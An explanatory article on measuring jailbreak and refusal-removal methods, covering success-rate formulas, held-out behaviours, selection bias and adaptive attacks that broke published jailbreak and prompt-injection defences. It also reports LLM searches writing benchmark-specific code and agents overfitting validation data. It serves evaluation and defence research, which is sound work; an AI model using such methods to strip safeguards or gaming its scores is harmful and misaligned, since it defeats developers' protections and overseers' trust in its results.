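# Held-out behaviours in the evaluation of adaptive jailbreak and refusal-removal methods

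## Adaptive attacks, refusal removal and the success rate

Jailbreaks and refusal removal are two ways of getting a large language model (LLM) to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Evaluators measure both by their success rate, the percentage of harmful requests on a list for which the method works. Some methods, however, learn from the requests on the list, either beforehand or during the test. Their success rate, like a model's accuracy on its own training data, is then a poor guide to how well they work on new requests. The standard remedy is to test on held-out behaviours, which are requests that played no part in building the method.

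### Safety training and two ways around it

After an LLM has learned to produce text, its developers fine-tune it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, towards responses that people or other AI models prefer. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this training often leaves a model with a refusal mechanism, so that it recognises harmful requests and declines them.

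*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a model's safeguards and draw out responses that the model would normally refuse to give. The benchmark tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the same harmful requests, first in plain form and then altered by eleven known attacks. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

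Refusal removal makes a model refuse less by editing its weights or steering its internal activity while it runs, which anyone who holds the weights can do. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, studied abliteration, a family of such edits fitted on a few hundred contrasting prompts.

A behaviour is a specific harmful request or outcome that a test tries to elicit, and it is the basic item of a jailbreak benchmark. The target model is the model whose safety training is being tested. The judge is the classifier, model or person that decides whether a response counts as harmful, or as a refusal. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) uses all three to state the attacker's task: given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

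Most behaviours in the literature come from a few public lists:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, holds 520 requests that an LLM wrote; Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for the same thing.
- HarmBench (2024) holds 510 behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 with images, and comes with an official validation and test split.
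- JailbreakBench (2024) pairs 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, which show whether a model refuses too much.
- StrongREJECT (2024) holds 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, with a scorer that grades how specific and convincing a response is.

These lists are old for this field, but studies from 2026 still use them. For example, some of Young's test prompts come from the last three lists.

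### From verdicts to a rate

Suppose a test covers n behaviours and makes m attempts on each. Write yᵢⱼ = 1 if the judge counts attempt j on behaviour i as a success, and 0 if not. The attack success rate (ASR) over attempts is

ASR = (1 / nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ

Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for one behaviour in this way, as the share of test cases that elicit it, and an average over behaviours gives the formula above. Many papers report a different quantity under the same name. They give the method several attempts and count the behaviour as a success if any of them works:

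ASR@k = (1 / n) · Σᵢ max(yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₖ)

The success rate here is measured per behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore call the term "attack success rate" misleading, since it suggests a share of attacks when the figure is a share of attack goals. The two shares can differ greatly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%.

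That calculation assumes all behaviours are equally hard, which is rarely true. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own success probability. For example, if half the behaviours never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time on each attempt, the average per attempt is still 1%, but ASR@90 is now about 42%, because more attempts don't help with the first half.

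For refusal removal the usual figure runs the other way and counts what is left. Young calls it residual refusal: the share of held-out harmful prompts whose response an automatic judge labels a refusal. With rᵢ = 1 for a refusal on prompt i,

residual refusal = (1 / n) · Σᵢ rᵢ

A lower refusal rate means more thorough removal. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the ASR, because a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful. The ASR also depends heavily on the judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' work, one attack scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when an LLM judged the substance.

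### The adaptive loop

Some attacks are fixed: they alter every request in the same way whatever the target model replies. An adaptive loop uses the replies. In outline it runs like this:

1. The procedure makes an attempt. For a jailbreak, that is an input to the target model aimed at one behaviour; for refusal removal, it is a candidate edit, which the procedure tries out on a batch of requests.
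2. The target model responds.
3. The judge returns a verdict, often as a graded score.
4. The procedure changes something in the light of that verdict.
5. It tries again, until the score passes a threshold or the budget of attempts runs out.

In *Membrane* (2026), a paper about defending AI agents, each attack uses its own search method on each behaviour until it reaches the judge's threshold or uses up its query budget, and the evaluators keep the highest-scoring interaction.

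Adaptive methods differ most in the fourth step, in what they change and how long the change lasts. Some start a new search for each behaviour, using the results of earlier attempts on that behaviour to shape later ones but carrying nothing over to the next behaviour. Many older automated attacks work this way, including the iterative refinement and branching search methods that *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) reviews.

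Other methods carry state over from one behaviour to the next. This state can be the weights of an attacker model, an LLM trained to produce attacks. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports one experiment in which each attacker trains on a single behaviour and another in which a single attacker trains jointly on eight. The state can also be a stored library. *Learning to Coordinate* mentions one system that reuses strategies it discovered earlier and another whose parts share an "experience bank". In refusal removal, the carried state is the edit to the model's weights, since the model then uses the same edited weights for every request.

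An attack that starts afresh on every behaviour can still carry over information from earlier ones if someone chose its settings because they worked well on those behaviours. This is the simplest form of carry-over, and it is easy to overlook. Maple and colleagues, for example, ran published attacks in a range of configurations on about 15 development prompts and took forward the configurations with the highest success rates.

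The distinction determines what a success rate measures. A fresh search has to be rerun in full for each new behaviour, so the success rate measures the search procedure together with its budget. Carried state gives a finished product, and it is natural to ask whether that product works on behaviours that were not used to make it.

### Training, development and test data

Machine learning has long handled such questions by splitting data into a training set and a test set, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes as the one simple trick the field depends on. Developers fit the model's weights on the training set. A flexible model can do well there by picking up accidents of the particular examples, so its training accuracy tends to overstate its ability. The test set contains examples from the same source that were not used for fitting, and accuracy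 on them estimates how the model will do on new data.

A development set usually sits between the two. Developers use it to make choices that the fitting does not settle, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training. The weights are not fitted to it directly, but developers keep whichever version scores best on it, so that version's score is partly due to luck. They therefore need a third set that nobody consults until the choices are final.

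The mapping onto jailbreaks is direct, with behaviours in place of examples. Seen behaviours are those whose verdicts influenced the method, whether through training, search or selection. Development behaviours count as seen. Held-out behaviours influenced nothing in the method before it was scored on them. Four of the works above divide their material as follows:

| Work | Fitted on | Choices made on | Scored on |
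|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (attacker model) | 8 behaviours | no separate set in the split | the same 8, and 39 held-out behaviours |
| Young (model edit) | contrasting prompts | development prompts | 972 held-out prompts |
| Maple and colleagues (published attacks) | no new attacks developed | about 15 development prompts | 264 other prompts |
| *Membrane* (a defence that learns from attacks) | 80 HarmBench behaviours | no separate set in the split | 320 other HarmBench behaviours |

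The last row is a reminder that defences learn too, and that their scores need the same care.

Papers name their sets inconsistently, so a reader has to check how each set was used. In *Membrane*, "eval" is the held-out set. *The Safety Operator* (2026) divides 300 pairs of prompts into three equal parts, and its "eval" part is distinct from its test set. HarmBench uses "validation" for its development behaviours.

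Holding behaviours out at the start is also not enough if the loop keeps running during the test. A library that is still growing then carries lessons from earlier test behaviours into later ones. In frozen evaluation, the evaluator prevents this by fixing the carried state before scoring, so test verdicts cannot change the method. The frozen state comes from one run, meaning one complete training or search from one random seed, and another run can produce a different state. In the eight-behaviour experiment, three runs of each method against each target model give three separate scores for each pairing.

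### One percentage, three claims

In a hypothetical case, an attacker model trains on 50 behaviours and succeeds on 45 of them. Its developers then freeze it and test it on 40 new behaviours of the same sort, and it succeeds on 20. Both 90% and 50% are correct success rates for this attacker. The optimism of the first figure is the rate on seen behaviours minus the rate on held-out ones, which here is 40 percentage points. If a paper reports only the 90%, readers have to work out what it is a rate of, and there are three possibilities.

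1. The method succeeded on this share of these behaviours.
2. The method would succeed on about this share of new behaviours of the same kind.
3. The method would succeed on about this share of new kinds of behaviour, or against new target models.

The first claim is a description. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it with a drug trial in which 65% of the treated patients survive three years, against 40% of the rest. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the drug is better is an inference about patients who were never enrolled, and people usually care about that inference. Likewise, few readers want to know how an attack method performs on 50 particular sentences from a public list. The first claim is still useful, because a single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

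The second claim needs a sample that represents a larger population. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly in general. Hardt (2015) warned in *The reusable holdout* that findings in one sample may not generalise to the population behind it. This failure is more likely when a method has adapted to the sample, and wider error bars do not correct for it. The evaluator needs behaviours that come from the same source but that the method has not seen.

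The third claim is the broadest, and an ordinary random split does not test it, because the same kinds of harm appear on both sides. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) tests it more directly, using training sets restricted to a narrow category of harm to find out whether what a model learns there spreads to other unsafe behaviour. The same problem arises with new target models. Maple and colleagues report that attacks optimised against one model or model family do not always transfer to a more varied set of models. Their rules exclude any model used to build or tune an attack from the targets, but they discovered after collecting the responses that one target had been used this way. They kept it in and warn that its measured weakness may be overstated.

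Chouldechova and colleagues' formal description of a jailbreaking method makes the three claims easy to tell apart. They treat the method as a process that takes in a system, a set of prompts and a judge, and produces a set of attacks. The evaluator then scores those attacks with a system, prompts and a judge, which may differ from the ones used to produce them. If the prompts are the same at both stages, the success rate supports the first claim. The second claim needs at least fresh prompts from the same source, and the third needs prompts of another kind, or another system.

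## Why scores on seen behaviours run too high

A method that uses the judge's verdicts on a list of behaviours can become fitted to that list. The verdicts can affect the parameters the method fits, the successes it stores and reuses, and the choices someone makes by comparing scores, and one method may involve all three. These differ in how much they can retain about individual behaviours, and so in how far they can raise the score on seen behaviours above the score on new ones.

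### Three channels

In a loop that trains an attacker model, each verdict shifts the model's weights towards whatever worked on that behaviour. Part of the shift helps with any request, but part only with requests on the training list. An LLM has so many weights, and the lists are so short, that the model can learn both.

Refusal-removal methods instead fit an edit, usually to the target model's internal activity on contrasting prompts, before any judge scores the outputs. An edit's rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change a weight matrix, limits how closely it can fit those prompts. In Young's comparison, edits that remove one or a few directions from the model's internal activity have ranks of one to six, while Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, a newer method that optimises the edit directly, uses rank 50. Young warns that this method's objective may overfit its prompts.

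When the loop has already succeeded on a behaviour, a stored library can retrieve the winning attempt, so its success rate on seen behaviours approaches 100% even if the library helps little elsewhere. Entries that describe a general approach may carry over to new behaviours and entries specific to one request will not, but the score on seen behaviours looks the same with either kind.

Selecting the best-scoring setting or checkpoint retains the least information about the seen behaviours, because each behaviour influences only the choice. Young's study also selects this way. The editing tool had a nominal budget of 100 search trials for each model and method, and Young kept the trial that left the fewest refusals on development prompts, within a cap on how far the edit changed the model's prediction of its first output token. The headline figures come from held-out prompts, so any luck the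 winning trial had on the development prompts does not inflate them.

Held-out behaviours close all three channels, but a loop that has learned which responses a judge wrongly accepts will still gain from the same errors on new behaviours. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had scored attacks on the same metric the attacks optimised, which they said can lead to substantial gaming. They recommend scoring with held-out classifiers as well as on held-out behaviours.

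### The luckiest of 100 configurations

Selection looks harmless, since it stores almost nothing, but a hypothetical case shows how much it can add. A developer tries 100 configurations of an attack. Every one of them truly succeeds on 30% of behaviours, and the developer scores each on 50 behaviours. The standard error of a single score is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

so the scores scatter around 30% by chance. If they are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean:

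expected best score ≈ 30% + 2.5 × 6.5 points ≈ 46%

The developer reports the winning configuration's 46% success rate on the 50 seen behaviours, but it succeeds on 30% of new behaviours, like every other configuration. The reported score is 16 percentage points too high, even though no configuration learned anything from the 50 behaviours.

The same calculation for other sizes gives these expected best scores, with a true rate of 30% throughout:

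| Configurations tried | 50 behaviours | 200 behaviours | 400 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| 100 | 46% | 38% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 41% | 37% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations tried: going from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles it. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of behaviours, so using four times as many behaviours halves it.

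The calculation treats the 100 scores as independent, which overstates the problem. All the configurations face the same 50 behaviours, and some behaviours are easy or hard for all of them. Let ρ be the correlation between two configurations' results on the same behaviour. A share ρ of the variance is then common to every score, moves all the scores up or down together, and cannot help any one configuration to win. Only the rest feeds the selection:

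expected best score ≈ 30% + 2.5 × 6.5 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the expected best score falls from 46% to about 41%. With ρ = 1, all the configurations score the same, so picking the best one adds no upward bias. The sampling error they share remains, since 50 behaviours that happen to be easy raise every score.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. For equally accurate models, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which would lower the best score among 100 configurations to about 40%. Variants of one attack may well be this similar. Attacks that work in different ways may fail on different behaviours, which would bring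 the inflation closer to the independent case.

In practice configurations also differ in quality, and the top score is a mixture of merit and luck. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied what the luck does to the choice itself. Write G for the true performance of a setting and g for its estimate on a finite sample. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

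E[(g − G)²] = (E[g − G])² + Var(g)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Bias matters little for choosing a setting if it shifts all settings alike, but variance matters a great deal, because a search for the best estimate favours settings whose estimates are too good by chance. Cawley and Talbot showed this by tuning a classifier on 1,000 artificial samples of 64 examples each. The estimated error fell throughout the tuning, while the true error fell for roughly 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

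They also compared two ways of tuning on 13 benchmark data sets. One tuned the settings once on all the data and then split the same data for testing. The other repeated the tuning inside each split, without the test part. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error rate on all 13 sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, with only two settings to tune. These differences are small, but many were as large as the typical gap between competing algorithms. In a further comparison, another common shortcut most favoured the selection procedures with the noisiest estimates. Such inflation can therefore change which method appears to be better as well as how good it appears.

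Jailbreak development sets are often so small that measured success rates are very noisy. With about 15 development prompts, the number in the MLCommons benchmark, the measured rate has a standard error of 12 points when the true rate is 30%. Scoring the chosen configuration on other prompts keeps lucky development results from inflating the published rate, but that configuration may still not be the best one.

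### Reading the same test set many times

So far the 100 configurations were fixed in advance, and for a fixed list there is a standard correction. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent results can stray from its true value. For k configurations it gives

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 100 configurations, we can be 95% confident that every score is within 29 percentage points of its true value if the test uses 50 behaviours, 10 points if it uses 400, and 1 point if it uses 50,000.

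An adaptive loop violates the assumption behind this bound because it builds each new candidate after seeing the scores of earlier ones. The bound would have to cover every candidate the loop might have built under any sequence of scores, which is far more than the loop actually tries. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis. Mania and colleagues put the error for k fixed candidates on the order of √(log k / n), while a simple adaptive strategy can raise it to the order of √(k/n). Once the number of rounds approaches the number of behaviours, the worst-case bound is useless.

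In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data kept back for testing), each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. An imaginary analyst kept only the attributes that had a large enough correlation with the label, with the same sign, in both sets, and then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A single test on 10,000 examples would have had a standard error of half a percentage point, so the excess came from using the holdout set to choose the attributes.

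Their remedy, a procedure they call Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about the holdout set, which the analyst never sees directly. It compares the analyst's result on the training data with the result on the holdout data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they are not, the procedure returns the holdout result with a little random noise added and counts this against a limited budget. In the coin-flip example, it gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

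A related argument counts bits. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout set fits into b bits, the analysis can have ended in at most 2ᵇ ways, and the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times the chance for a single fixed analysis. The count separates the ways of using verdicts quite sharply. Suppose a developer works for 100 rounds on 50 behaviours:

- Choosing one of 100 configurations fixed in advance takes less than 7 bits in total.
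- Reading the overall success rate after each round and reacting to it takes up to about 570 bits, since the rate has 51 possible values.
- Reading all 50 verdicts after each round takes up to 5,000 bits, and more if the judge gives graded scores.

These are upper limits, and a loop may use little of the information it receives. But they show why a loop that receives individual verdicts has more opportunity to overfit than a developer who sees only the average.

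Machine-learning competitions face the same problem, because entrants resubmit after seeing their score on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a simple way to exploit this. An entrant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that happened to score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. In their simulation, the combined entry scored well above chance on the 4,000 labels used by the leaderboard but was still guessing on the other 8,000. Their Ladder algorithm blocks most of this by publishing a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. They proved that its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root.

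Recent work applies these ideas to AI agents that carry out research. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told agents only whether each model they submitted beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 points for the earliest model and 4.7 points for the last. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) covers agents that keep or discard changes to themselves after testing on the same benchmark. Each decision to keep a change leaks information about the benchmark, so the method spreads its permitted error over every possible history of such decisions.

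None of these mechanisms helps much with a short list of behaviours. The margin of error that Bertran and colleagues guarantee is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of examples, so with 50 behaviours instead of 5,000 it would be ten times as wide, between 24 and 47 points. A developer with a short list is better off setting some behaviours aside and not looking at them.

### Scoring each behaviour before learning from it

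Setting behaviours aside leaves fewer for training, which matters when there are only a few hundred, and some loops are meant to keep learning while in use. In *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), Blum, Kalai and Langford analysed a method they called progressive validation, which uses each test example first for testing and then for training. After training on its initial data, the learner predicts one test example, records whether it was right, adds the example to its training data, and retrains before predicting the next. The estimate is the average of the recorded results.

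For an adaptive loop this means scoring each behaviour with the carried state as it stood before the loop learned anything from that behaviour. Let sᵢ₋₁ be the state when behaviour i arrives, and let p(s) be the true success rate of state s on new behaviours. If behaviour i is a fresh random draw, then its verdict yᵢ, given everything that came before, has the expected value

E[yᵢ | past] = p(sᵢ₋₁)

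and the average verdict over the pass estimates the average of p over the states along the way. The states depend on earlier behaviours, so the results are not independent of one another. Blum and colleagues showed that this does no harm, because the proof needs only that each new example be independent of the state that faces it. Hoeffding's guarantee holds as it would for an ordinary test set of the same size. In one experiment on artificial data, 15 examples used this way gave a better classifier and a better estimate of its error than 19 examples with a conventional holdout set. Both used ten examples for testing.

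If the library keeps growing during a test, the score is still valid, but it measures the loop's average state over the test instead of its final state. Suppose the loop's true success rate climbs steadily from 10% to 50% during one pass. The score will be near 30%, well below the final rate. Scoring the final state requires freezing the library and testing on behaviours that the pass did not use.

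Several common practices break the argument. On a second pass through the list, every behaviour has already influenced the state, so only the verdicts from the first pass count. Retries cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the loop fails on a behaviour, updates its state in response, then retries and records a success, that success comes from a longer search on that one behaviour and does not show how the state performs on an unseen request. Choosing the best of several passes brings back the selection channel.

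Near-duplicate behaviours inflate scores even in a single pass. If a behaviour late in the list rewords an earlier one, the method's state has in effect already been adapted to it, so the state lacks the required independence from the behaviour being scored.

The order of the behaviours also affects the score. The guarantee assumes that each behaviour is a random draw, but public lists often group requests by type of harm. In a grouped list, the loop adapts to one category and is then scored on more of the same, which raises the score on most behaviours and lowers it at each change of category. Shuffling removes this bias, but a single shuffle can still give a misleadingly low score, for instance if behaviours that a well-trained state could have beaten come at the start, when the state is weak. Repeating the pass in several random orders, each time from an empty state, shows how much the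 score depends on the order.

### Why reused image benchmarks held up

When researchers checked the most heavily reused test sets in machine learning, they found that the problems described above were much smaller than the worst-case theory allowed. Their figures are from 2018 and 2019 and cover the image classifiers and competitions of that time.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. After almost ten years of tuning against the original sets, accuracy on the new ones was lower by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. That looks like the result of overfitting, but the pattern across models points elsewhere. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

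- an adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning to the particular test images;
- a distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder as a group;
- a generalisation gap, which is random sampling error.

With 10,000 new images, sampling error was about one point. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones despite having more tuning behind them, the opposite of what we would expect if adaptivity had caused the rest of the drop. Each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with 1.1 points on the new one. The figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Accuracies on the easiest new images alone almost exactly matched the original ones. A smaller study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had already concluded that tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set had not led to overfitting.

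The three-way split is also a useful caution for jailbreak research. A drop in score from seen to held-out behaviours may come from optimism in the seen score, or the held-out behaviours may be harder. Randomly dividing one list, rather than comparing two different public lists, makes the two sets equally hard on average.

The other large study covered 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants see their score on a public part of the test data and the final ranking uses a private part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. Among the few exceptions in the accuracy competitions, one had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from just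 seven people. In a third, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not random draws from the same source.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this robustness. Mania and colleagues stress that models make similar errors, which reduces how much any one of them can gain by luck. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether they have beaten the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies can be described briefly, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a test set. When they compressed their agents' strategies to 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave them to a fresh agent without the validation data, it largely reproduced the original performance. In the same study, however, agents overfitted when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise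 the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, and the compressed descriptions no longer reproduced the gains.

The reassuring results apply to an adaptive jailbreak loop only to the extent that it resembles those image benchmarks and competitions. ImageNet's reused set has 50,000 images, while the main public lists of harmful behaviours have between 100 and 520 entries, closer to the Kaggle exceptions. A loop can also receive more feedback than Kaggle entrants, who see one number per submission. It can get the verdict on every behaviour and sometimes the target model's full response.

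The most important difference is how the test data influences the method. Image researchers fitted their models on separate training data and used the test set mainly to choose between designs, so the studies are evidence about the effect of that selection. They do not cover a loop that trains its weights on the scored behaviours or stores its successes on them. Unlike a short general strategy, a library entry that works on only one request also makes the method's description longer without helping on other requests.

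Newer studies of automated research suggest that the results of LLM-run searches deserve particular suspicion. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that LLMs searching for better programs under selection pressure wrote benchmark-specific code without being asked to cheat. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), agents designed training data for other models. Held-out tests showed that the search produced real gains, but also revealed the risk of overfitting to the score the agents could see.

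For loops that only select, the image results and the arithmetic agree fairly well. A developer who picks the best of ten similar settings on 400 behaviours, with a ρ of 0.6, can expect about 2 points of inflation. A loop that trains an attacker or fills a library on 50 behaviours has almost none of the conditions that limited inflation on ImageNet, so measuring its inflation requires experiments that score it on both seen and unseen behaviours.

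## Attacks optimised against one behaviour at a time

Some attacks do not need to be tested on held-out behaviours. A person who wants a model's help with one harmful task can spend all their effort on that task and does not care whether the attack works on others. An evaluator imitating this person should fit the attack as closely as possible to a single behaviour, score it on that behaviour, and start from scratch on the next. This close fit is the threat the evaluator wants to measure, whereas fitting a classifier to its test data would make its score misleading.

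### A lower bound on weakness

Let A be the set of all attacks that an adversary could use under the rules of the test, and write sᵢ(a) = 1 if attack a makes the target model produce behaviour i. The model's worst-case weakness is the share of behaviours that at least one of these attacks can elicit:

W = (1 / n) · Σᵢ max over a in A of sᵢ(a)

Nobody can try every attack. The evaluator tries some set Tᵢ on behaviour i and reports

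ASR = (1 / n) · Σᵢ max over a in Tᵢ of sᵢ(a) ≤ W

The inequality holds for any choice of Tᵢ, because Tᵢ is part of A and its best attack cannot do better than the best attack in A. A successful attack proves that the model can fail on that behaviour, but failed attempts do not rule out that another attack would work. Extra optimisation raises the measured rate towards W but never above it.

The argument depends on a reliable judge. If the judge counts harmless responses as successes, the measured rate can exceed W, and a long search has many chances to find such errors.

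### The precedent in image classification

The reasoning comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define a classifier's worst-case loss as

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

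Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, D measures how far the altered image x′ is from the original, and ε is the limit on that distance. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker looks for a separate alteration for each image.

Carlini and colleagues explain why random testing is not enough. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary looks for failures deliberately. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers who propose a defence to attack it themselves, with attacks designed for that defence. These attacks give an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

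The measured worst case can depend heavily on whether the strongest attack is chosen for each input or for the whole test set. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two images and two attacks, each of which fools the classifier on a different image. Each attack has a 50% success rate, so reporting attacks separately gives a worst case of 50%, but an adversary who tries both on each image always succeeds. With n images and n attacks that each work on a different image, the best single attack has a success rate of 1/n, while trying every attack on each image still succeeds 100% of the time.

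Suppose that a developer runs 100 configurations on every behaviour and, instead of reporting the inflated score of the luckiest one, counts a behaviour as broken if any of them works. Selection then happens separately within each behaviour. The resulting rate is accurate for a larger attack with 100 times the budget, because running all 100 configurations on a new behaviour would do equally well on average. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) criticise jailbreak papers for reporting only a few parameter settings when success varies substantially between them. They propose a measure called union coverage, which pools the results of an attack's variants.

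*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also recommends taking the best attack for each image. It compares running a final adaptive attack on a finished defence to evaluating a trained model on test data, so the designers must not have tuned the defence against that attack.

Goodfellow lists conditions that the adversary has to meet. The adversary must be able to try many attacks on the same input and see which works, which is difficult if the provider bans accounts that seem to be experimenting. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for such testing. Anyone who has a copy of the model can avoid this obstacle. If the model's output is random, an attack that worked once may also fail when reused.

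A worst-case rate also doesn't show how hard the attacks were to find. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) describes an image defence that is partly effective around every image but has a worst-case accuracy of 0%, the same as no defence. Likewise, an ASR of 100% shows that every behaviour on the list can be obtained, but a model that complies on the first attempt gets the same score as one that complies on the ten-thousandth.

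### What attacks on given behaviours have broken

By 2020, this kind of testing had already overturned many published results on image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single attack strategy would have worked against all 13.

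*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first released in 2024) reported the best-known jailbreak result of this type. Its attacks had a 100% success rate on 50 AdvBench requests for many models of the time, including three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the response the top score of 10 out of 10. The best earlier figure for the largest Llama-2-Chat model was 38%, though on a different set of requests.

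For most of the open-weight models, the researchers adapted one part of the attack to the target model and searched for another part separately for each request. They write that for this second part there is "no distinction between the 'training' and test requests". When they checked the responses by hand, they found that about 20% of those the judge marked as successful on Claude 2.1 were false positives, so the 100% success rate for that model is not a true lower bound.

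Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same reasoning to 12 published defences for LLMs. Two of these protect against jailbreaks. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with methods they adapted to it, and got these results:

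| Type of defence | Defence | Benchmark | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (jailbreaks) | HarmBench | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | HarmBench | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | instruction-following tasks | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo | 90% or more |
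| Filtering | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Nasr and colleagues ran their automated search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Most of the AgentDojo rates in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. On the smaller GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that allowing more queries would raise these figures.

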